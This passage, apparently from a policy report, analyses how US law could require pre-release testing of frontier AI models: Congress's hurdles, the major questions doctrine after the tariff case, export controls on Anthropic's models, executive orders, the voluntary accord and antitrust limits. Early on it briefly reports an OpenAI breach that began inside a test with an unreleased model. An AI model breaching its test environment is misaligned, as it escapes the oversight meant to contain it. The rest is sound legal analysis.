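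Congress also ordered the asteroid search and the 2022 risk assessment without waiting for a disaster, but neither cost any company much. These cases suggest that Congress can act early when no established industry has to pay, but that it usually restricts an established industry only after people have died. A handful of well-known laws cannot prove this, and they leave out all the bills that failed with little notice. If the pattern holds, the example rule would be hard to pass, because it would restrict some of the richest companies in the world before any catastrophe.

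AI has already caused incidents short of a disaster, and Congress has been quicker to introduce bills in response than to pass them. Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. The breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not cover the breach that prompted it.

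Public opinion could partly substitute for a disaster in getting Congress to act. In a September poll by AP and the research group NORC, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. But the exit poll combined AI and data centers, and voters angry about electricity bills may not care whether the government can stop the release of an AI model.

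### A new committee

Democratic Senator John Hickenlooper wants a select committee on AI, a panel outside the permanent committees. Senator Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee with the House while running for Senate Democratic leader. He lost to Chuck Schumer on December 1, and Schumer has not taken a position. Cruz said that removing AI from existing committees "makes no sense". In the House, Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries has declined to rule out a select panel, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues. National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026) explains that the House will decide on select committees in January, when it adopts its rules.

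The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, created by the 1946 act, is the precedent that supporters need. It had nine members from each chamber, with no more than five of each nine from the same party. Most joint committees only study or oversee a subject, but this one could send bills to both chambers. All atomic energy bills went to it, so sponsors did not have to satisfy several chairs, and the House and Senate usually started from the same text. The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", so committee members had access to secrets that few others in Congress saw.

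Those advantages helped the committee write important laws, including the 1954 act that allowed private reactors. It could also correct the commission. In 1956 the commission approved construction of a reactor near Detroit despite doubts among its safety advisers, and it kept their report from the public. Senator Clinton Anderson, the committee's chair, objected, and the following year Congress gave the advisers a statutory role and required the commission to publish their reports on reactor applications.

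But the members also wanted nuclear power to grow, and often pressed the commission to move faster. The same small group promoted the industry, oversaw its regulator and controlled the relevant bills, so critics in the rest of Congress had few ways to influence nuclear policy. Congress abolished the committee in 1977, after opposition to nuclear power had grown and other committees wanted some of its jurisdiction.

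A joint AI committee with the same powers could have handled the June draft in place of eight separate committees. Such a committee would be harder to create now than in 1946, when atomic energy was new and fewer committee chairs had jurisdiction to lose. A select committee without the power to send bills to the floor could hold useful hearings, but it would add another group to consult. And a committee whose members saw AI mainly as a race with China might block the example rule more reliably than eight separate committees would.

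Bringing everyone together does not guarantee a bill either. In 2023 Schumer, then majority leader, held nine closed-door forums on AI for senators. The forums led to a report recommending at least $32 billion in spending over three years, but not to a major safety law. Hickok and Rotenberg, who opposed the secrecy at the time, partly blame it for that failure in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026). Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving negotiations. Public hearings would at least have left a record for the next Congress to start from.

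### Must-pass bills and technical staff

Congress passes a defense authorization bill every year, so a smaller measure attached to it needs no floor time of its own. The 2022 law on global catastrophic risk passed this way. So did the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which coordinated federal research and led to a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Trump vetoed the defense bill that contained it, for unrelated reasons, and Congress overrode him for the only time in his first term.

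That precedent matters for the example rule because a President willing to veto an AI bill might hesitate to veto the defense bill. Lawmakers are trying the same route this winter with limits on selling advanced chips to China, and both Johnson and Jeffries have supported adding them. But a few senior members negotiate the final defense bill, mostly in private, and they tend to drop anything that could lose it votes, as they did with state preemption in 2025. The method suits a proposal that most members already accept, and most don't yet accept the example rule. Using the defense bill also gives other members little chance to examine a power to stop model releases before they vote on it.

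More technical staff would improve the bills, but there is little sign that a lack of expertise stopped them from passing. Obernolte has a graduate degree in AI, and his draft still ran into disputes over state laws and committee jurisdiction. Staff could help more with drafting mistakes, such as a compute threshold that developers may outgrow or a definition that misses the incident that prompted the bill. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen House members, plans to use its contacts in industry and intelligence to investigate failures quickly. That may help members understand an incident, but a caucus cannot send a bill to the floor.

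### The case for keeping the hurdles

The obstacles to passing a law also stop bad laws, such as the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The House passed it by a single vote in May 2025, as part of its version of the budget bill. The Senate's limits on reconciliation then made Cruz redesign the proposal, and opponents had several more weeks to organize against it. If a narrow House majority could have made law alone, California, New York and Illinois might have been unable to enforce their frontier safety laws. People who want the example rule benefited from some of the same obstacles that make it hard to pass.

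The hurdles to passing a law matter more because statutes are hard to correct. Repealing a bad threshold or an abusive stop power takes another bill, which has to get through the same committees, win 60 votes in the Senate and get past the President. A law that needs support from both parties is also more likely to survive the next election, which helps companies plan around it and helps the agency hire people to enforce it.

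This argument is strongest when Congress can safely wait. After an accident just above the FRONTIER Act's 50-casualty line, Congress could pass a better-informed law, though only after people had died, as in 1938. After a catastrophe as Livermore defines it, Congress might not get that chance. Bills on both kinds of risk go through the same procedure, and committee chairs can let a bill die without having to say which kind they think they are taking.

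## Using older laws for new technologies

When Congress doesn't pass a bill, an agency can look for the power it needs in a law it already administers. This requires no vote in Congress, and the agency's lawyers can start work immediately. Many older statutes contain broad phrases, partly because the legislators who wrote them knew they couldn't list every future hazard, and officials can often find one that seems to cover a new danger.

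The Supreme Court has recently made it much harder for agencies to apply older laws to new technologies. Judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, and for the most important rules they expect Congress to have clearly given the agency the power to act.

### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" for an action of extraordinary economic or political significance. Judges are especially suspicious when an agency claims a sweeping new power under an old statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026).

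| Case | Power the agency claimed | Text it relied on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000) | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could regulate tobacco | Authority over "drugs", including non-food articles "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body" | The FDA had no power over tobacco |
| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) could impose a vaccine-or-test rule covering 84 million people | A duty to ensure "safe and healthful working conditions" | The Court blocked the rule |
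| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could push the country's power generation away from coal | Authority to set the "best system of emission reduction" | The EPA had no such power |

Nicotine plainly affects the body, so the FDA had a good argument from the text of the law. But the agency had said for decades that it had no authority over tobacco, and Congress had passed several tobacco laws that assumed cigarettes would stay on sale. Congress gave the FDA power over tobacco in 2009, nine years after the agency lost in court.

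OSHA lost because the majority thought Congress had authorized it to regulate workplace dangers, whereas people could catch Covid-19 anywhere. An agency that used a workplace law to stop an AI model would face the same objection, since a model that helps someone build a weapon is not mainly a danger to the developer's employees.

In the third case, the EPA could make a coal plant run more cleanly, but the majority thought moving the whole country to other fuels was a different kind of decision. This was the Court's first majority opinion to use the name "major questions doctrine".

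### The tariff decision

In the most recent major case, President Trump imposed tariffs on almost every trading partner in 2025 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. The act lets a President "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and the government collected more than $200 billion from the tariffs, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*.

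In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 on February 20, 2026, that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs. All six justices in the majority agreed on the textual reasons. A tariff is a tax, and the government could name no other statute in which the power to "regulate" includes the power to tax. When Congress lets a President impose tariffs, it uses words such as "duty" and usually sets limits. The act also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax.

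The six disagreed about whether they needed the major questions doctrine:

- Chief Justice Roberts applied it, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett. They thought a power this large needed clear authorization, particularly because no President had used the act for tariffs in almost fifty years.
- Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, thought ordinary reading was enough. She counted 99 combinations of verbs and objects in the provision and found that none of the other 98 raised revenue.

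Justice Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito. He thought that the act clearly covered tariffs and that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs anyway.

The government had also argued that judges should read emergency statutes generously because their purpose is to let a President respond to the unforeseen. Roberts rejected this, noting that dozens of emergencies under the act are still in force, including one from the Iranian hostage crisis more than forty years ago. The government claimed that courts could not review a declaration of emergency, which would have left only a veto-proof majority in Congress able to restrain the President. Roberts quoted a 1952 opinion warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Gorsuch cited an 1841 English case holding that a mine manager had no authority to borrow on the owner's credit, even in a sudden crisis.

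Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined Roberts's passage on emergencies, so it is not binding. But a majority of the Supreme Court had already rejected a similar argument in 2023, when it stopped the Biden administration from canceling $430 billion in student debt. An agency therefore can't assume that courts will read its powers more broadly because a danger is severe.

Justices who have applied the major questions doctrine disagree about what it is. Barrett once illustrated it with a parent who gives a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the children have fun. Most people would understand that this doesn't cover two days at an amusement park and a night in a hotel. Barrett sees the doctrine as this kind of common-sense reading in context, so clues short of an explicit grant can be enough to show that Congress gave an agency a power. Gorsuch treats it as a firmer rule that protects Congress's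 constitutional power to make law. He concedes that agencies had strong textual arguments in several of the cases they lost.

Ronald Levin, a law professor writing in The Regulatory Review, concludes that the doctrine may matter less than it seemed to. Neither Roberts nor Gorsuch suggested that he would have read the act differently without it, and Levin thinks Barrett's support has become nominal. Levin may be too optimistic about agencies that regulate American companies. The three dissenters objected to using the doctrine in foreign affairs but still accept it elsewhere. Counting them, six justices support some version of it for domestic rules, and a safety rule for American AI developers looks more like the EPA's power plant rule than a tariff.

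### Smaller rules and clearer grants

Even an agency's less ambitious rules can be challenged in court. From 1984, judges generally accepted any reasonable agency reading of an ambiguous statute, a practice known as *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright* (2024). Judges must now find the best reading themselves, using "all relevant interpretive tools", according to Mondaq's *Tax Law Increasingly Subject To Administrative And Constitutional Law*, though they may still find an agency's expertise persuasive. Congress can also write discretion into a statute, for example by telling an agency to require "appropriate" measures. Judges then check only that the agency stayed within its limits and acted reasonably.

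The nondelegation doctrine limits the power Congress can delegate to agencies, even when the statute is clear. Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" that sets out a general policy and the boundaries of the agency's power. The Supreme Court struck down two delegations in 1935 but has applied this test deferentially since. For instance, it has let the EPA set air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health".

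In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld 6–3 a program in which the Federal Communications Commission collects money from telecommunications companies to subsidize service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The statute sets no fixed limit on the amount, and opponents of broad delegation had hoped the Court would adopt a stricter test. The Court declined, but Kagan's majority opinion said that Congress must give more guidance when an agency's action will affect the entire national economy, and several justices would restrict delegation further.

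An explicit grant from Congress would probably give an agency the power it needs for the example rule. An agency that tries to find that power in an old law is much less likely to succeed.

### Laws that might cover AI models

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memo from the Institute for Law & AI, ranks existing laws by how useful they might be. It puts the Defense Production Act and export control regulations among the most promising, but says that robust oversight would almost certainly need new legislation. For the example rule, the power to stop a release is much harder to find in existing law than the power to require tests.

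Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 so that the government could obtain what it needed for national defense. President Biden relied on it in a 2023 order on testing AI models, which Trump revoked in 2025. The act's main powers let the President gather information about the industrial base, support production with loans and grants, and make companies prioritize defense contracts. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) argues that none of these powers fits a requirement to hand over a model for vetting. The Mercatus Center also argues that Biden's order overreached, but Ball is a fellow there, so its view is not fully independent. The power to gather information might support a demand for test results that bear on defense, but it would not let anyone stop a release.

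The government has used export controls to take AI models off the market. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those in the United States, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Tech Policy Press reported that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably screen users by nationality. The department later lifted the controls, and access began returning on July 1 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

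The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order. One was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on military-intelligence uses. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review points out that this regulation concerns users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, while the order covered foreigners from all countries. The letter also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

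The 2018 act is a better legal basis than the emergency law in the tariff case, because Congress wrote it specifically for export controls. In *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, Del Terzo (2026) considers the act strongest for technology with clear military uses, where the President has some constitutional authority of his own. For civilian technology, the President has little such authority to rely on if the statute is unclear. Del Terzo also says the act's interagency review requirement helps make it more specific. But according to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls told a House committee that the Anthropic order had no such review and didn't need one.

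Even if a court upheld such an order, export law would be a poor substitute for the example rule. It imposes no general duty to test models before release. It restricts access by foreigners, so a developer that could check its users' nationality could keep selling a dangerous model to Americans. The regulations also exempt some widely disseminated software, an exemption that Anthropic could plausibly use, according to the Harvard essay. That exemption could be especially important for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that the Court's rulings have left little room to regulate such models.

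Judges may never settle these questions. Del Terzo notes that companies subject to export controls have reasons not to sue, because a lawsuit invites more scrutiny from the officials who decide on their licenses.

Consumer protection law lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The FTC could probably pursue a developer that lied about its safety tests. It might also argue that releasing an untested model is unfair, but it would have to show that the release is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. That likelihood would be hard to prove for a disaster that has never happened. The agency would also face skeptical Supreme Court justices. According to Mondaq's *Justices Roberts And Gorsuch Cast Doubt On The FTC’s UDAP Rulemaking Authority*, Chief Justice Roberts called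 the idea of unfair or deceptive practices "startlingly abstract" in a June 2026 case about the President's power to dismiss FTC commissioners, and Justice Gorsuch was even more critical.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets a President "prohibit" certain transactions as well as regulate them, so a ban would fit its wording better than a tariff did. But the transaction must involve property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and the threat must come largely from abroad. An American company releasing its own model to American users falls well short of these conditions. Ball and Frazier quickly dismiss both IEEPA and the Communications Act of 1934 as a basis for compulsory vetting.

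An agency could improve its chances in court by claiming a narrower power. Requiring a few developers to report the results of tests they already run would cost little and might not raise a major question, while claiming the power to keep the most valuable products of some of the country's richest companies off the market almost certainly would.

### How older laws worked for biotechnology

In its 1986 Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, the White House assumed that existing statutes were mostly adequate for genetically engineered organisms. The FDA would handle food and drugs, the EPA would handle pesticides and some microbes, and the Department of Agriculture would use its authority over plant pests.

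Using existing laws spared the government a long fight in Congress and put experienced agencies to work quickly. But the Agriculture Department's power covered only organisms that can injure plants, and most engineered crops do not. Many developers, though, used a bacterium that causes plant disease to carry new genes into a crop, or included DNA from a plant virus, so the department could treat the crop as a possible pest until it had evidence otherwise.

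Developers could avoid the US Department of Agriculture's plant pest rules by changing their methods. Scotts, a lawn care company, engineered a Kentucky bluegrass to survive the weedkiller glyphosate. It used DNA from other plants and shot it into the cells with a gene gun, so no plant pest was involved. In 2011 the department concluded that these rules did not cover the grass. It had reviewed glyphosate-tolerant crops made with the plant pest Agrobacterium, though the trait and its likely effects on farms and wild plants were much the same. The department also declined to use its separate power over noxious weeds to regulate the grass.

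Courts have generally held the agencies to the words of the old laws, with mixed results:

- In 2013 a federal appeals court ruled that once the department had found an engineered alfalfa was not a plant pest, it had no power to keep regulating it. Opponents worried about cross-pollination and heavier use of weedkiller, but the plant pest law did not cover those harms.
- In 2019 a federal trial judge accepted the FDA's claim that it could regulate engineered salmon under its power over new animal drugs, because the inserted DNA was meant to change the animal's body.
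- In 2024 another trial judge threw out the Agriculture Department's 2020 overhaul of its rules, which had tried to put more weight on a plant's traits. The problem was how the department justified its exemptions, and it had to return to the older system.

The salmon decision shows that a broad definition in an old law can cover technologies very different from those it was written for. But the judge made the decision before *West Virginia* and *Loper Bright*, and the case concerned one company's fish, not a large part of the economy.

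The bluegrass case is the closer parallel to AI. The department regulated the method because its statute gave it no better way to regulate the trait. Commerce likewise regulated who could use Anthropic's models because export law gave it no direct power over their release. In both cases, a company could avoid the rule without making its product safer.

### The case for and against these limits

Supporters of the doctrines argue that voters should be able to hold someone responsible for the country's largest policy decisions, and that voters can remove members of Congress but not agency staff.

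Gorsuch's most practical argument is that it is usually easier to correct a ruling that wrongly denies a power than one that wrongly finds a power in an old statute. Congress can correct either mistake by passing a law, but a President who wants the power will sign a law that grants it and veto one that takes it away.

People who want AI regulation may also have reason to welcome the limits. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, objects that the administration took control of AI releases without explicit authority from Congress and almost entirely in secret. It warns that a President could use this power to favor political allies or a company his family has invested in. *Here are some ways SCOTUS can constrain federal agencies* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, treats the major questions and nondelegation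 doctrines and the end of judicial deference as remaining checks on agencies that now answer more directly to the President. Farber (2026), in *Gorsuch is (Partly) Right*, agrees that broad emergency and national security delegations invite abuse but rejects Gorsuch's solution.

The main argument against the doctrines, which Kagan made in her *West Virginia* dissent, is that Congress cannot foresee new risks. She argued that legislators know they lack expertise and can't predict how circumstances will change, so they write broad laws to let agencies deal with new and large problems. A judge who rejects a rule because the problem is new and large then defeats the purpose of the law.

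The test is also hard to apply in advance. Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* (2023), by two former Federal Communications Commission officials, argued that nobody could know whether a new AI agency's important decisions would survive in court. It also raised the possibility that the doctrine was merely a partisan tool against Democratic policies. The tariff case is some evidence against that, since three conservative justices applied the doctrine against a Republican President, though three others did not.

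The strength of these objections depends on how long Congress takes to respond. Congress took nine years to respond to the tobacco case, while people kept smoking and scientists learned more about the harm. Gorsuch's point that Congress can correct a wrongly denied power is much less reassuring for a danger that could cause irreversible damage within a few years.

### What Congress would need to write

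The opinions in the tariff case give useful guidance on drafting. Roberts contrasted the emergency law with statutes that clearly allow tariffs. One of those mentions "duties" by name, caps them at 15 percent and ends them after 150 days. Others require an investigation, public hearings or a published finding first. A law for the example rule could follow the same pattern:

1. It should name the powers, saying that the agency may require tests before release and may "prohibit or suspend" the release of a model.
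2. It should say which developers and models it covers.
3. It should state what officials must find before they stop a release, and how long the order can last.
4. It should list the dangerous capabilities and expressly let the agency add others of comparable severity.

Explicit wording of this kind should satisfy even Gorsuch's version of the doctrine, and it should also meet the current nondelegation test. The Court has upheld a law that let the Attorney General temporarily restrict a drug to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". That power is close to the FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk".

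The TikTok ban is a recent example of Congress fixing a weak legal basis. Trump first tried to ban the app in 2020 under the emergency economic powers law, and courts blocked him because that law exempts information and informational materials. In 2024 Congress passed a statute aimed at apps controlled by foreign adversaries, and the Supreme Court upheld it.

The fourth item on the list addresses much of Kagan's concern. Congress doesn't have to predict every dangerous capability if it states clearly that the agency may add new ones. But the agency could still lose in court if it used that clause for something very different, such as the effect of AI on jobs. Precise limits can also cause problems, because a judge is unlikely to let an agency use a general phrase about safety to extend a computing threshold like the FRONTIER Act's.

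Clear wording may also lose votes. The Brookings writers, who worked on the Telecommunications Act of 1996, recalled that its ambiguities were essential to passing it because members who disagreed could each support the same vague text. A bill that explicitly allows officials to stop the release of an AI model leaves much less room for such ambiguity.

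## Acting by presidential order, emergency power or voluntary agreement

A President can act much faster than Congress. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws (Mondaq, 2026). On June 2, President Trump signed an order on reviewing such models. His officials had finished designing the reviews by August 3, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have up to 180 days after the bill became law to write its requirements.

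Without a statute that clearly covers the release of AI models, Presidents have mostly asked developers to cooperate or used the government's power over funding, purchasing and exports.

### Powers that need no new law

| Power | What it requires | Whom it binds | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to agencies | The President's signature | Federal officials | Any President can revoke it |
| Defense Production Act | A link to national defense | Companies that receive an order or a demand for information | Officials withdraw it, or Congress lets the power lapse |
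| Emergency economic powers | A declared emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad | People under US jurisdiction who deal in property with a foreign interest | The President ends the emergency or fails to renew it each year, or Congress ends it by a law he can veto |
| Export controls | A national security or foreign policy reason | Anyone who sends the item abroad or shares it with foreigners | The Commerce Department lifts them |
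| Funding conditions | Money that Congress has provided, and terms within the limits it set | Recipients of the money | The grant ends or the agency changes its terms |
| Purchasing rules | Authority under procurement law | Contractors, and often their subcontractors | The agency or a court lifts them |

The Supreme Court's tariff decision has made emergency economic powers a riskier basis for new policies. Export controls are easier to use. Congress exempted actions under the 2018 export control act from notice and comment and from the usual court review of agency decisions, so in June the Commerce Department could order Anthropic, without any public process, to cut off foreign users.

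The Defense Production Act lets officials demand information they need to carry it out, even from companies that neither export anything nor sell to the government. Anyone who willfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. A frontier developer could easily pay the fine, so the prison term is the more serious penalty.

### The 2023 order

President Biden used the Defense Production Act in his October 2023 order on AI, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). He told the Commerce Department to require companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to report their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. But developers did not have to pass any test, and officials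 could not stop a release.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly. Once finished, the regulation would have been harder to repeal than the order. The department was still working on it when Trump returned to office in January 2025 and, within hours, revoked Biden's order, which was less than 15 months old.

Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press reported that Democratic Senator Mark Warner welcomed Trump's 2026 order but complained that the administration had to "redo something it hastily dismantled in its first year." The new order is much weaker than the old one in one respect, because it doesn't require companies to report anything.

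### The June 2026 order and the unpublished framework

Trump postponed signing his order in May, saying he didn't want to slow innovation. The final text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a review in these steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models are "covered frontier models".
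2. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The final order allows 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft, and states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models. If officials find a dangerous capability during that period, the order gives them no power to stop the release.

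The classified test is also narrow. It measures cyber capabilities, so it might not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. The August framework may be broader. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes reports that the framework covers closed, state-of-the-art models that present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing said nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

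The voluntary review appears to leave out open-weight models, even though a developer cannot recall one after people have downloaded it. Nolan notes that this would also exclude the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most, though their developers were unlikely to join a voluntary American review anyway. The government would reportedly hold submitted models in secure environments and limit access by the developer's own employees, which goes further than many earlier proposals. This could reduce the danger from models that companies use internally before release.

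*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. The White House had not published the framework by September 10 and does not appear to have done so since. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that companies don't have to disclose the results of a review or even say whether they took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive", but outsiders cannot check what officials tested or found.

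Some secrecy seems reasonable, since a developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it, and a detailed list of worrying capabilities might help attackers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that officials may need to withhold parts of the framework. Its signatories, who range from the left-leaning Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, want to see the standards and procedures. They argue that a framework shared only with the largest companies could entrench them, and that Congress needs the text to turn the reviews into law. Publishing the basic procedures would probably not help an attacker.

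Mondaq's analysis suggests that participation could also become nearly mandatory, because a developer that stays out risks national security scrutiny and reputational damage. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed its export controls on Anthropic's models, which showed other developers what officials could do. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned that the government's role in choosing early users could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

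### The September accord

The voluntary accord of September 29 commits developers to more than the June order does. Each company promised to have outside auditors, a board committee, and an internal team to check that its controls work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord does not provide a common auditor or a single testing method. Two companies could therefore both report meeting its terms after running tests of very different difficulty.

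Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks saw the companies as already "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The administration has since added dates. Besides the December 31 deadline for hiring outside auditors, the companies agreed on December 3 to set up their internal teams by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Their boards' committees "will aim to" meet by the same date. These dates make broken promises easier to notice, but breaking one still carries no penalty.

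Trump also created the SI Force, a task force of senior officials, in October and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and the dangers of excessive regulation. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the task force's charter proposes studying whether AI companies should have to report security breaches to the government. Such a duty would probably need a statute, which is why Representative Trahan objected that the task force lacks backing from Congress.

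Voluntary agreements also cover only the companies that sign them. In July 2023, seven companies made earlier promises to the Biden White House, including safety tests by independent experts, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023). Amazon and Microsoft were among the seven, but neither signed the 2026 accord.

### Antitrust limits on joint restraint

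Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reports that the accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Meetings between competitors raise a question under the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. OpenAI could lawfully hold back Astra 6.1 on its own, but if it and its rivals agreed to hold back their models, a court might treat this as an agreement to limit supply, which is often illegal whatever the motive.

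Safety is a weak defense to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had barred its members from bidding competitively. The engineers argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Court replied that they should take this argument to Congress. Companies have more room to share test methods or warnings about security flaws, because each remains free to decide what to sell.

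Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work doesn't need to wait for one. AP reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division on September 18, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. The case is difficult for the subscribers because they have to show that the companies actually agreed on something, and rivals don't break the law merely by expressing similar opinions.

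A waiver from the administration would give the companies only partial protection. The Justice Department can promise not to sue, but private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still do so. A President also can't make an illegal agreement lawful by signing it.

Congress can grant exemptions from antitrust law, and the Defense Production Act already contains one. If the President finds a direct threat to national defense, officials can approve a voluntary agreement among competitors, who then have a defense against antitrust claims for what they do under it. The attorney general must first find that an agreement less harmful to competition would not work. FEMA used this procedure in 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate during the pandemic. The procedure might cover joint work on safety tests, but Congress wrote it largely to expand supply, so an agreement to delay AI models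 would be hard to justify under it.

There are good reasons to keep any exemption narrow. In 1969 American carmakers settled a federal lawsuit accusing them of conspiring to delay pollution controls. AI developers allowed to set safety standards together could likewise agree on weak ones, or on ones that only large companies can afford to meet.

### Pathogen research and synthetic DNA

The government has relied on funding conditions for longer in biology than in AI. It pays for much American research, so it can restrict dangerous experiments without a new law. In 2014 the Obama administration paused new funding for some "gain-of-function" studies that might make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread. In 2017 the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review.

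These conditions generally don't apply to work that the federal government doesn't fund. In 2022 researchers at Boston University combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with an early strain of the Covid-19 virus. The university said it had not needed to clear the experiment with the National Institutes of Health (NIH) because it had used its own money. Federal law does bind private laboratories that handle listed pathogens, but a newly engineered pathogen may not be on the list.

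Federal policy on synthetic DNA has a similar gap. Someone could order pieces of DNA from a commercial supplier and assemble them into a virus. To prevent this, a careful supplier compares each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it checks who the customer is and why they want the DNA, and refuses the order if the answers are unsatisfactory. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told agencies to require researchers with federal grants to buy only from suppliers that screen orders. The requirement gave suppliers a commercial reason to screen, but a privately funded customer could still go to one that didn't.

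On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed an order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, that halted federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready. The order gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the screening requirements and 120 days to replace the wider policy on risky research, which was due to take effect on May 6. Researchers who broke the new terms could lose federal funding for up to five years.

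NIH soon suspended dozens of projects, but the science office missed both deadlines. A President can evidently stop funding within weeks, but writing a replacement policy, like writing a regulation, takes expert staff and agreement among agencies. Meanwhile, laboratories and DNA suppliers had to plan without knowing the new requirements.

The order also gave officials 180 days to produce a strategy for research that is not federally funded, and told them to propose legislation if existing powers were inadequate. Binding every laboratory and DNA supplier would almost certainly require a statute. Attaching conditions to federal funding would work even less well for AI, because frontier developers raise most of their money privately.

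### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Contracts give the government more influence over AI companies than grants do. In July 2025, for example, Trump barred agencies from buying AI "infused with partisan bias", CIO Dive reported. The Pentagon used its purchasing power much more harshly in its dispute with Anthropic, which had signed a $200 million contract with the department that month.

Anthropic and the Pentagon could not agree on military use of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in February that the Pentagon had also threatened to use the Defense Production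 Act to force the company to remove its restrictions. On March 3, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instead declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, which let the Pentagon bar other contractors from using Anthropic's products in Pentagon work.

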